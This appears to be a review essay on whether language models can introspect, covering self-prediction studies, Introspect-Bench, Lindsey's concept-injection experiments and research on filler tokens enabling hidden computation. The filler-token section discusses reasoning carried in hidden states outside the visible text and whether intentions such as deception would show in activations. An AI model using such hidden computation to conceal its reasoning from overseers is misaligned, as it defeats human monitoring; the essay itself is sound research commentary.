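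The comparison depends as much on what the observer may do as on what the observer sees. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Dillon Plunkett and others fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices, such as which condo to buy, for 100 imaginary people. For each person, the researchers drew random weights for five attributes, which they never included in the training data. When they later asked GPT-4o how much each attribute counted, its answers had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. Nobody could have inferred those weights from the one conversation in which the model reported them. But an observer who can give the model more choices can calculate them, which is how the researchers measured them.

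The outsider does not have to be a language model, since the definition refers to "any process". Singh and colleagues re-examined a study by Li Ji-An and others in which Llama 3.1 8B learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from its hidden states. A simple linear classifier matched or beat the model when given only the input embeddings, the numbers that stand for each token before any layer has processed it. When the labels had no connection to the meaning of the text, the model did little better than always giving the most common label, so it had apparently predicted the original labels from the words.

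The choice of observer also affects how to interpret a more favourable result. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had models decide questions such as whether a patient has heart disease and then explain their decisions. Other models used these explanations to predict what the first model would decide about a similar patient. Their predictions were more accurate with self-explanations than with explanations from outside models that had given the same answer, even when the outside models were stronger. The outside models saw only the question and the answer, so a model that had reasoned in writing could have given more useful explanations by drawing on text they hadn't seen. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but concealed text can't explain all of the advantage, because it also appeared in Gemma 3, which does not write out reasoning first.

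### Predicting one's own answers

In self-prediction, a model predicts its own answer to a question it has not yet answered. This makes it easier to control what the model and the outside observer each know. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used self-prediction in an influential early test. It says that a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, which has M1's training data and gets the same question, does not. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" does not qualify, since many models can work it out. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might qualify, unless M1's training data recorded its failures.

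In the test, a model might see the words "Near the summits of Mount" and have to predict the second character of its continuation. If it would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". Binder and colleagues asked for a property of the output because a model could predict the whole output by ignoring the question and continuing the sentence. They also asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, and whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

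"Looking Inward" did not allow any chain of thought in self-prediction, on the hypothesis that basic introspective abilities do not depend on it, and left the alternative for later work. With a chain of thought, M1, the model predicting its own behavior, could write "Fuji", read the second letter and answer "u". M2, the model predicting M1's behavior, would write its own continuation, perhaps "Everest", and answer "v". M1 would do better only because it had read its own text, and anyone who saw that concealed text could have given the same answer. A self-prediction advantage therefore suggests access to internal states only if the model had no chance to write first.

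Binder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, then tested both on new kinds of task. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time, although it was generally the more capable model. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because in a separate check GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points for the older GPT-3.5.

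The ability depended heavily on training. Before training, GPT-4o correctly predicted its own behaviour 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer. Training may only have taught it general facts about its habits, so Binder and colleagues then changed those habits. They fine-tuned the trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions that asked the model about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so they had at least partly followed the change.

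The suggested mechanism is self-simulation. The network computes its likely answer in the earlier layers of a forward pass, then uses later layers to extract the property it was asked about, without writing the answer down. This would explain why the models could not predict the main character of a story they would write or the sentiment of a film review, since a forward pass has too few layers to compose either text. It does not explain why Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in to a user who questioned its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

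Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation would involve privileged access but deny that it amounts to introspection in the strong sense. For that, they also require second-order computation, meaning that the network represents something about its own representations. A model that classifies the mood of a film review uses its hidden states to do so, but nobody says it is introspecting on them. Extracting the second letter from a simulated answer seems to be the same sort of operation. Requiring second-order computation makes their definition stricter than Song and colleagues', which concerns only how reliable the process is and how much computation it takes.

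Even that definition doesn't clearly settle whether self-prediction counts as introspection. Binder and colleagues point out that anyone who wants to know what a model would answer can just run it on the question. For short answers, this takes about as much compute as asking the model for a forecast, and it is far more reliable than a forecast with 48.5% accuracy. A third party who may prompt the model, as the footnote allows for temperature, would therefore predict the model's answers better than the model does. Yet Song and colleagues cite this same study as evidence of privileged self-access. These positions are hard to reconcile without a rule about when the third party may use the model.

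### How much similarity between models explains

Llama and GPT-4o differ in size, design and training data, and these differences may explain why a model predicts itself better than an outsider does. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) presents a test that controls for how similar the models are.

They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure for model $A$ is the difference in the log probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

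$$\Delta\text{Direct}_A = \log P_A(S_1) - \log P_A(S_2)$$

For the second measure, $\Delta\text{Meta}_A$, they asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English, and compared the probabilities of its possible answers. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match its own direct measure more closely than they match another model's. But every model is also most similar to itself, so they checked whether being the same model made any difference beyond what similarity would predict. They tested 21 open-weight models, from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

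They found no such difference. When two models had similar direct measures, one model's answers also tended to match the other's probabilities better, but a model's answers did not track its own probabilities any better than its similarity to itself would predict. The correlations were low, never above 0.25, though most models could do the grammar task. A second experiment gave the same result for predicting the next word in encyclopedia articles, news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

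Similarity accounts for whatever advantage a model had over less similar ones on these tasks. Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest that the missing control may also help to explain Binder and colleagues' result, but this is still a conjecture. Song and colleagues did not repeat the self-prediction task, and their models had no training in reporting on themselves. They also allow that larger commercial models might do better. Settling the question would require training a near twin on M1's behaviour and testing whether M1 still predicts itself better than the twin does.

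The two explanations may be compatible. Suppose a model predicts other models' answers, as well as its own, by working out what it would answer itself. It will predict itself best, a very similar model fairly well and a very different one badly. The similarity explanation predicts this pattern, yet the model has used an internal route to predict its own answer. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which classes such results as "self-modeling", similarly argues that models predict themselves better because each has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, but that this does not show that they are explicitly aware of how they process things.

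Under Song and colleagues' definition, a near twin of the model counts as a third party. A model that predicts its own behavior no better than its twin predicts it could fail even if its prediction came entirely from hidden states. The same model could pass if the only other models available were very different from it. The definition concerns how useful it is to ask the model about itself, which depends on the alternatives. It is less suited to finding out what happens inside the network.

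Later studies have found that models have an advantage over outside observers on some tasks and none on others. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models that learned to explain features of their own activations and to predict the effects of altering those activations or deleting parts of the input. They did better than other models trained to explain them, including more capable ones, though the other models did better the more they resembled the model they were explaining. Singh and colleagues think this advantage follows from the architecture, because a network already works with its own representations, while an outside model has to learn to translate them.

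In contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that when Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's, the outsider did as well as the model itself in both cases. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that a model's own representations better predict whether its answers are correct than another model's do, but only for factual questions on which the models disagree. It found no such advantage in mathematics. Information in a model's representations may also never affect what the model says about itself. In a survey of the field, van Duijn and colleagues call the results on privileged access mixed.

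### Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, March 2026) introduces Introspect-Bench, a benchmark meant to measure self-prediction in leading models with no special training. The paper's definitions start with a model's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each next token $a$ after the text $s$. A model has policy introspection if it can accurately compute some property of this policy, such as the second word it would write. It has mechanistic introspection if it can do the same for properties that also depend on its parameters, including facts about its activations or circuits. Introspect-Bench tests only policy introspection, so a high score does not show that a model can describe its hidden states.

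In Introspect-Bench, Naphade and colleagues forbid chain of thought so that a model cannot simulate its own output in writing and then read the answer from it. The model could still simulate itself in its hidden states, which no instruction can prevent. Binder and colleagues, who also banned chain of thought but for a different reason, regarded this internal simulation as a likely mechanism of introspection.

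The benchmark has four tasks with 796 items in total. A model predicts a particular word of its own answer, identifies which of several similar prompts led to a text it wrote, writes clues to help a fresh copy of itself guess a word, or predicts its choice in an ethical dilemma. Naphade and colleagues also had models do the tasks for one another. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). If there were no real difference, a gap this large would occur about one time in 50.

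The paper concludes that leading models exhibit "privileged access to their own policies". The comparison is useful because it needs no fine-tuning, but it does not control for similarity between the predicting model and the model it predicts. By design, the tasks favour questions on which models give different answers, and on such questions a model that relies on its own tendencies will predict itself best. One analysis removes differences in general skill and in how hard each model is to predict, but that would not remove an advantage due to similarity.

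The paper's text compares each model with the average of all the others, but the caption of the main chart refers to the average of the best-scoring ones. A table of results includes an unexplained row labelled "Self Introspection", whose average of 64.19% is lower than those of five of the named models. On the clue task every model scored above 90%, so that task can hardly distinguish between them.

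The ethical dilemmas provide the most ambitious test. The researchers generated 750 and kept 196 on which three judge models disagreed strongly. For each one they collected the probabilities a model gave to the two options after reasoning step by step, and averaged them over ten runs. They then asked the model to forecast, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning. As a baseline they also asked it to decide directly. They measured how far each set of probabilities $q$ was from the reasoned ones $p$ by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

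$$D(p \,\|\, q) = p_A \log \frac{p_A}{q_A} + p_B \log \frac{p_B}{q_B}$$

which is zero when the two agree and grows as they move apart.

For GPT-5.2, the forecasts were on average much closer to the reasoned choices than the direct answers were. This shows that GPT-5.2 answers differently when asked for a forecast, and that the difference goes in the right direction. Naphade and colleagues say it "definitively shows" that models have latent access to their long-term behaviour, but an average divergence doesn't distinguish foresight from hedging, which is a simpler explanation. The divergence penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a model can improve its score merely by becoming less sure. Suppose reasoning leads to 60% for option A and 40% for B, and the direct answer is 95% and 5%. The direct answer has a divergence of about 0.56. A forecast of 50% for each option reduces that to 0.02,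 although it contains no information about what the model will choose.

Another weakness is that the baseline compares GPT-5.2 with its own direct answers. This does not rule out that an outsider could have predicted the choices equally well from a general idea of where careful reasoning tends to lead. GPT-5.2 is not among the eleven models listed for the cross-model comparisons. The baseline prompt also differs between the appendices. One version is simply a request for the probabilities, while the other includes an instruction to think carefully first and then output only the two numbers. It seems doubtful that the answer to the second version should be called a "gut" response.

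Naphade and colleagues looked for a mechanism in a different model, Qwen3 32B. With the forecasting prompt, attention in one late layer was spread more widely over the earlier text than with the direct prompt. Copying the wider pattern into the direct run accounted for 23.9% of the shift in the model's answer. This helps explain how the two prompts lead to different answers, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge. A prompt could have the same effect by making the model attend to more of the dilemma, even if the model had no representation of its own future reasoning.

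Even a forecast more accurate than any outsider's would be an odd case of introspection, because the model makes it before the reasoning takes place. It has no concealed text to read yet and no past computation to describe. Schwitzgebel's conditions limit introspection to what is happening now or happened a moment ago, so at most the model could be reporting a present disposition to reason in a certain way. A correct forecast does not show whether the model detected such a disposition or only inferred a likely answer.

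## Restricting introspection to the model's hidden states

Comparing a model with outside observers shows whether asking the model about itself is worthwhile, but not how the model arrives at its answer. Jack Lindsey's definition in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* concerns that process. He says that a model demonstrates "introspective awareness" if it describes some aspect of its internal state and the description meets four criteria: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation.

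### The four criteria

Models' reports about themselves are often inaccurate. Models claim knowledge they lack, deny knowledge they have, and misdescribe how they do arithmetic. For example, if a model says that it calculated 17 × 20 by doubling 17 and adding a zero, but the network recalled the answer as a stored fact, the report is inaccurate.

Grounding means that the description depends causally on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a correspondingly different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but it may say so only because its developers trained it to, without inspecting its own architecture. This criterion is close to Comșa and Shanahan's causal condition but somewhat stricter. For example, the model discussed earlier tends to answer LOW whatever sentence it has written. A high temperature makes it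 answer HIGH more often, but LOW remains its usual answer, so the report doesn't change with the temperature in the way that grounding requires.

Internality requires that this causal influence stay inside the network and not pass through the model's sampled outputs. A model may detect that someone has jailbroken it, meaning tricked it into ignoring its safety training, because its earlier replies look strange. Similarly, if researchers alter a model's activations so that it keeps returning to one topic, it may detect that tendency after a few sentences. Neither case satisfies internality, because the model learns something true about itself by reading its own outputs.

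A report can pass the other three tests without metacognitive representation. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while they stimulate neurons that push it to say "love". It begins "I am thinking about", a normal way to answer the question, and the stimulation then makes it say "love". The sentence is accurate and depends on the stimulated state by an internal route, but nothing in the model represented that state before the word came out. Lindsey therefore also requires an internal representation of the state itself, something like "a thought about love", that exists before or during the report and helps to produce it.

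Lindsey looks for a representation of the model's own state indirectly, by asking whether the model notices any unexpected thought. If altering the model's activations gives it an impulse to say "love", that impulse would not by itself make it answer "yes" to this question. Lindsey argues that if the model says yes when researchers have altered its activations and no when they haven't, it must first have registered something about its own state. He acknowledges that his experiments do not identify these representations directly.

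The criteria concern whether a response demonstrates introspection. A model could in principle introspect and say nothing, as people who cannot speak or write presumably do, so failure to meet the criteria does not prove that introspection is absent.

### Why it makes no difference if the text is concealed

A token is an output once it has been sampled, whether or not the interface shows it to the user. Internality therefore applies to concealed reasoning text in the same way as to the visible answer. If a model reads "17 × 20 = 340" in its concealed text and tells the user that it multiplied by 20 first, the report fails internality because it relies on sampled text, even though the user could not see that text.

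Lindsey calls this kind of inference "pseudo-introspective" and thinks it lacks the "private" quality that people associate with introspection. He still describes it as important and useful in practice. A model that can infer from its own replies that it has been behaving oddly might well correct itself.

Lindsey states the criterion in two ways, and a report can meet one but not the other. The first version requires that the state not influence the report through the model's outputs. The second requires that no one could infer the report's content from those outputs. Suppose a model has written "17 × 20 = 340" and later says that it had 340 in mind, and that it got this from cached activations and ignored the text. The report meets the first version but not the second. The second makes more sense as a rule of evidence, because when the answer can be inferred from the text, a correct report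 cannot show whether the model used the text or its activations. Lindsey uses it this way in his injection experiments, where he credits a model with detecting a concept only if it does so before mentioning the concept.

Under the causal version of internality, no model can introspect on its sampling temperature, however sophisticated its self-report. A sceptical writer on an internet forum has described how a model might estimate its temperature by comparing the tokens in its text with the activations that preceded them and checking how often unlikely tokens had come up. The writer doubts that this would work well, because a forward pass can read the late layers of earlier passes only in its own late layers, which leaves little computation for using that information. Even if the method worked perfectly, information about the temperature would reach the report through the sampled tokens,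 because temperature directly affects nothing else. Internality therefore excludes the report, whereas Song and colleagues could count it as introspection, provided no outsider could do as well with the same amount of computation.

### Facts about a model and states of a model

Lindsey nevertheless prefers Song and colleagues' definition to the others he discusses, because privileged access is related to internality. He agrees with them that Comșa and Shanahan's definition counts a model as introspecting when it infers its properties from its own transcripts. He says Kammerer and Frankish's definition fits his requirement of metacognitive representation but does not address grounding or internality.

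Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from one's training data. Lindsey considers this too weak, since a model could learn such facts by reading its latest outputs, which are not in its training data. He also objects to the word "facts". "If you asked me for the next number, I would give an even one" is a fact about how a model would behave, while "I am representing an even number now" describes a state. Lindsey would call knowledge of the first kind self-modelling, self-knowledge or self-simulation, and keep "introspection" for access to states.

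A model can report a fact about itself correctly without using the internal state one would expect. Lindsey describes a case study in which the mechanism that determines whether a model recognizes a person or thing seemed to work separately from the mechanisms that retrieve information about it. A model built like this could output "I know who that is" without checking whether it can retrieve anything about the person.

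The sceptical forum writer makes a similar point. If someone asks whether you would say yes to "Was Lincoln the 14th president?", you need only consider whether he was, without examining your beliefs. The writer suspects that something like this explains why models trained to make risky choices describe themselves as risk-takers. The network may contain a description of the assistant as someone who likes risks, and use it both to make choices and to describe the assistant. Similarly, a model writing dialogue for Spider-Man can have him act bravely and call himself brave without examining anyone's mind.

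Of Lindsey's criteria, only metacognitive representation seems able to exclude the risk-taker's statement. The statement is accurate, it would change if the underlying description changed, and it does not depend on written text. The wording of a self-report also does not settle whether it concerns a fact or a state. "The second letter of my answer would be u" sounds like a prediction, but if the network has already computed "Fuji" in its earlier layers, the sentence may also describe something in its hidden states.

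### One forward pass or many

Another researcher, who tests models with games in which they can answer a question or pass, proposed a stricter condition in a forum post. The researcher defines introspection as the ability to form and use an internal representation in which an "I" truthfully bears some attitude, such as belief or certainty, towards one of its own cognitive states. The model has to construct this representation on the spot, so recalling a stored sentence such as "I am fairly sure I know where the dish is" would not count. The researcher also assumes that introspection can take place without any output, which for current language models means within a single forward pass. This limit is set for a practical reason, since once tokens have been fed back into the network, it becomes hard to tell direct knowledge of a state from an inference based on the text.

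One forward pass yields one token, so a model needs several passes to write "I notice a thought about bread". The limit to a single pass can therefore only apply to the point at which the model forms its judgement, or to tasks with a one-token answer, such as choosing whether to answer or skip a question. That pass also reads the stored keys and values for the question, without which the model would have no access to the question. In practice, the rule is that the model must write nothing between the question and the judgement.

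Internality is less strict than the single-pass rule. A report on how the network reached 340 could draw on the traces that this computation left in the key-value cache, even if the model had written dozens of tokens in between. Such a report would break the single-pass rule but satisfy internality, because it would not depend on the content of those tokens.

Some models seem to use cached states in this way. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's response and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. Altering the activations from before the word could change the answer, but the same alteration during the later question did not have a similar effect. He concludes that these models use their stored predictions of what they were about to say.

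A commenter on the forum post objected that the single-pass rule would exclude many legitimate kinds of introspection, because a single pass can do only a limited amount of thinking, a restriction that human minds do not face. The commenter argued that difficulty in distinguishing direct knowledge from inference is a shortcoming of our measurements and no reason to define introspection more narrowly. The commenter also cited a study of "filler" tokens, which have no relevant content, as an example of thinking that lasts for many tokens without taking information from them.

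The researcher conceded the point about measurement, admitting that they had made a technical difficulty part of a definition "without a principled justification", and then considered two imaginary cases. In the first, people make tiny movements of the tongue or eye whenever they introspect, and cannot introspect if someone prevents the movements. We would probably still say that they introspect. In the second, the man from an earlier example finds out that he knows where the dish is by hearing himself say "Cupboard". It seems wrong to say that he introspects, whereas the rest of us would consult a memory of the dish or a feeling of familiarity.

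The first case doesn't specify what the movements do. If a woman feels her tongue form the word "cupboard" and learns from this that she knows the answer, she is in the same position as the man, except that she makes less noise. If the movements merely keep the process in her brain going, and she learns nothing from them, they are more like filler tokens. The single-pass rule treats both versions alike, but internality excludes the version in which she learns from the movements and allows the other. The commenter's objection about measurement therefore does little to weaken internality, which excludes text for a separate reason, namely that a model reading its own text is doing what any other reader could do.

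In the end the researcher leaned towards dropping the ban on output and testing models both with and without written reasoning. The man who says "Cupboard" knows no more about himself than his listeners do, so the researcher suggested checking whether an observer model can predict the final answer from the written reasoning. If it can, the model may be like the man. If it can't, the model may have relied on something that isn't in the text. This test again depends on what an observer can predict rather than on how the model reached its answer, and a model could take an internal route to an answer that its text also reveals. In an informal trial, the researcher let Claude Opus 4.1 write freely before making its choice in one of the games. It often produced text that sounded introspective, but its performance remained marginal.

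### Thinking across meaningless tokens

If a row of dots between a question and an answer helps a model answer correctly, the benefit must come from the extra hidden states the network computes while processing the dots, because the dots themselves are meaningless.

The study the commenter cited, *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, was an early demonstration. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small four-layer network with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of multi-digit items, such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, the network must determine whether any three add up to zero in every digit position, ignoring carries and counting 10 as 0. In this list, 10, 73 and 27 do, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. With dots before the answer, the network reached 100% accuracy. Networks without dots failed on the harder versions even with five times as many training steps. The dots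 allow a simple method in which, at each dot, one layer adds a pair of items and the next layer checks for a third that brings the total to zero.

At the time, this showed more about what the architecture allowed than about what working chatbots did. Pfau and colleagues started with a network that had never learned a language. It learned to use the dots only when its training included worked solutions whose steps did not depend on one another. It did not learn to do so from solutions in which later steps built on earlier results, as they do in most human reasoning. Other researchers had already found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately.

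Much larger models have since turned out to benefit from filler text without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" They gave the models a few examples and added dots, or numbers or letters in order, before the answer.

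| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add a given number | 54% and 72% | Not reported |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% and 24% | 27% and 36% |
| Recall a name and pick out a letter | 61% and 70% | 69% and 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% and 61% | 18% and 36% |

A third large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition. Filler placed before the question did not help, and scrambled sequences helped less than orderly ones. Brauer and colleagues also cite earlier tests by Ryan Greenblatt, in which 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions with three linked facts.

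Better scores alone don't show that the models used what they had stored at the dots. To test whether they did, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They ran the model on both, then replaced the keys and values stored at the dots in one run with those from the other. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the next token, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer outright. The swap changed none of the text, so its effect must have come through the model's internal states. The same procedure had a weaker effect on the equations, where the model has to calculate the stored value rather than recall it. It changed the model's answer in about 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the other question's answer.

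A model can supply the dots itself. Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason, wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts when asked to. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 39% with 25 dots and 46% with 25 counting tokens, compared with 29% without filler. Kimi sampled these tokens itself, so the path from question to answer ran through its own text but didn't depend on the text's content. Internality should presumably allow this, because a reader can't infer anything from a row of dots.

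But filler tokens do not remove the limits of a forward pass. Hidden states can carry information to later tokens, but each step also moves the information up a layer. In a network with $L$ layers, a path through hidden states alone therefore contains at most $L$ layers of computation, however many filler tokens it crosses. A token the model writes goes back in at the bottom of the network, so writing $n$ tokens allows a path of up to about $nL$ layers. Pfau and colleagues describe the difference using the complexity class TC⁰, which covers problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Transformers stay within this class even with many filler tokens, whereas a long enough chain of thought can take them beyond it.

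This partly supports the commenter's complaint about limited thinking. A model allowed to use cached states from many tokens can do more work in parallel, but it still has to write something meaningful to carry out a long series of steps that depend on one another. For example, a model might detect a state internally, write "something seems odd here", and reason from that sentence to a conclusion about what is wrong. The first sentence could satisfy internality, but the conclusion apparently could not, because it depends on that sentence.

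The filler experiments also give a reason to doubt that hidden states are private. Brauer and colleagues translated the activations at the dots into lists of likely words and asked another language model what the first one had been reasoning about. Its best two guesses included the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of the examples that the models had answered correctly. Someone with access to the activations can therefore often read a state that the text does not reveal. Other states may be harder to read this way, because each hidden step in these tasks was a single number or name. An intention to deceive, for instance, may not show up as one likely word.

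The researchers in these experiments did not ask any model what it had computed at the dots. If DeepSeek V3 output "I looked up 74 first" after adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, it might have read the stored 74 or looked up tungsten again. Researchers could distinguish these by replacing the stored value and checking whether the report changed. Even if it did, the model might have used its own state without representing it.

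### Using a state and representing it

Singh and colleagues explain this distinction with an analogy from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. For example, an ordinary program might add 340 and 68, while a reflective one could also detect that it is storing an intermediate result called "first product". Every language model uses its hidden states, but second-order computation, in their sense, also requires the model to represent those states.

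Singh and colleagues show how a system could report on itself reliably without introspecting. Suppose that altering a model's activations makes the numbers in some hidden state unusually large overall, and that a feature of the network responds to large values by making the sentence "my activations were altered" more likely. The reports could be accurate, grounded and internal. But the feature could be the same kind of detector that the network uses for everything else, so they see no reason to call it introspective.

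This example weakens Lindsey's argument based on the model's answer "yes". Something in the network has to track the alteration before the model can answer yes, but whatever tracks it need not represent a thought as a thought. Lindsey himself suggests that an anomaly detector might explain the result, though it would have to be fairly sophisticated because what counts as normal activity depends on the prompt. Lindsey requires much the same thing as Singh and colleagues, but they disagree about how much a correct answer shows.

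Singh and colleagues borrow a test from the philosopher William Ramsey to decide whether a signal represents the model's own processing. Calling the signal a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable link in a causal chain. The metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature changes, but saying that it represents the temperature adds little unless the system uses it to stand for the temperature. A signal that meant "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many relevant kinds of abnormality, and the model should also use it for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence in an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate the signal from its usual cue, large activations, by testing unaltered activations that are large and altered activations that are not.

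Singh and colleagues acknowledge that none of this is a direct test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. They also limit their requirement to a strong notion of introspection, in which a mind inspects its own states through a dedicated capacity. They accept that the standard is easier to meet under theories that say people know their own minds by inference. Someone who holds such a theory can agree with all their claims about hidden states and still count a model's reading of its own reasoning as introspection.

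The sceptical forum writer doubts that using a state can always be distinguished from representing it. If an animal trained to call out when it sees red calls out at a red apple, is it responding to the apple or to its own experience of redness? More experiments might help, but one representation may serve both functions, in which case the question may have no clear answer.

The same writer gives a simpler explanation of how models recognise words that someone else has inserted into their output. Internet text sometimes contains nonsense followed by an explanation, such as that a cat walked across the keyboard, so a system that predicts text can predict better if it detects words that do not fit. It can save computation by reusing its stored expectations instead of recomputing them. This would be an internal route that spans many tokens, but the model might represent only that the text had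 become unusual, without representing itself as having intended to say something else.

A model's representation of a mental state might be genuine without being about the model. The forum writer asks why the representation should not be part of the model's picture of whoever is writing the text. Lindsey also leaves open how far models tie internal states to the assistant rather than to the user or another character. The definition in the game researcher's post requires an "I", which would exclude a representation that belonged to nobody in particular. An experimenter would still have to find out whom the "I" referred to.

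Another of the sceptic's examples concerns how general the ability must be. Suppose engineers occasionally copied a model's hidden state from one token to the next and trained the model to count the copies. It would probably become good at this, and its counts could be accurate, grounded and internal. But there is no reason to expect that it could then report its doubts or plans. Lindsey's definition allows a model to be aware of only some states in some contexts, and he thinks separate, narrow circuits are the simplest explanation of his results.

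## Experiments that alter hidden states and ask for a report

A model's correct self-report may be a guess based on the text. Researchers can test whether hidden states affect the report independently of the text by changing those states and leaving the text alone. If the report changes too, the text can't explain the change.

### How concept injection works

The main technique is concept injection, which Lindsey used on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It starts with a pattern of activations that represents a known concept. To get one for "bread", Lindsey would give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and record its activations at a chosen layer, at the last token before the reply. He did the same for many other words and subtracted their average, which removes whatever all such prompts have in common. The result is a list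 of numbers called a concept vector:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} h_w$$

Here $h_w$ stands for the activations recorded for the word $w$, and $N$ is the number of other words. In a new conversation, he added the vector to the hidden states at that layer, so that each state $h$ became $h + \alpha v_{\text{bread}}$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. If $\alpha$ is too low, the model responds as usual, and if it is too high, the model goes off topic and talks about the concept, or produces garbled text.

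In the new conversation, the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network. It is then asked whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model writes its reply. In control trials, the model gets the same prompt without an injection.

Lindsey credits a model only with claims it makes before it mentions the concept, because later claims could be based on the model's own text. In one trial with the word "amphitheaters", Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then wrote that its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then said yes. It probably reached that answer by a text route, by noticing the stray word in what it had written. When a reply opens with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the model has not yet written anything, and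 the prompt is identical to the one in the control trials. Only the altered activations can explain why it says yes in one case and no in the other, so the information must have reached the answer by an internal route.

This argument is stronger for noticing a thought than for naming it. The injection is still on while the model writes, so it may simply push the model into naming bread, as in Lindsey's "love" example.

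### What Claude models reported

Lindsey ran the test with 50 randomly chosen words on nine publicly released Claude models and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the replies. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, noticing the injection and naming the concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials, the released models never claimed to detect anything. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%.

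The 20% figure is the best result from a search over layers and injection strengths. Even Opus 4.1 failed in most trials, and sometimes a reply denied the injection while visibly showing its effect. With "ocean" injected, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

An injection might also make the model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and the number of yes answers did not rise. Another possibility is that injecting a concept such as bread makes the model more likely to talk about bread, and that claiming to detect a thought is just a way to bring it up. To test this, he used a prompt that invited the model to talk about any concept it chose if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 9 of 50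 trials. But when he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, the replies suggested real recognition in only 2 of 50 trials, so the model seems to need to know what it is looking for.

A second experiment tested whether an injection merely makes the model think it has read the word. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and injected an unrelated concept over the sentence's tokens. He then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence exactly. At moderate strengths, Opus 4.1 could often do both, and every model did well above chance, so the injected concept had not replaced the text. However, the injection makes the model more likely to output the word, so a model could name it without introspecting. This makes the experiment weaker evidence of introspection than the first.

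Lindsey reports, without giving figures, that the Opus models did substantially worse on this task when he removed the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt. The chance to write first may have made the models worse at reporting their hidden states, but the phrase may have helped for some other reason. Lindsey regards the result as proof that the ability exists in some setting, and makes no claim about how general it is.

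### Did you mean to say that?

In the third experiment, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then prefilled the model's reply, meaning that he wrote the answer himself, with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually answered that it was an accident.

A model could disown the prefilled word "bread" by judging from the text that it was an unlikely answer, as any reader could, or by checking its own stored prediction. To find out which, Lindsey injected the "bread" vector into the activations over the sentence, before the prefilled word. The text stayed the same, but Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often and invented reasons for having chosen it.

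Three controls suggest that the model used the stored prediction. Injecting a different word did not have the same effect, so the match between the vector and the prefilled word matters. Injecting "bread" during the later question did not have the same effect either. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the network, and injecting at the layer that worked best in the other two experiments had no effect. He concludes that models use several separate mechanisms in different situations.

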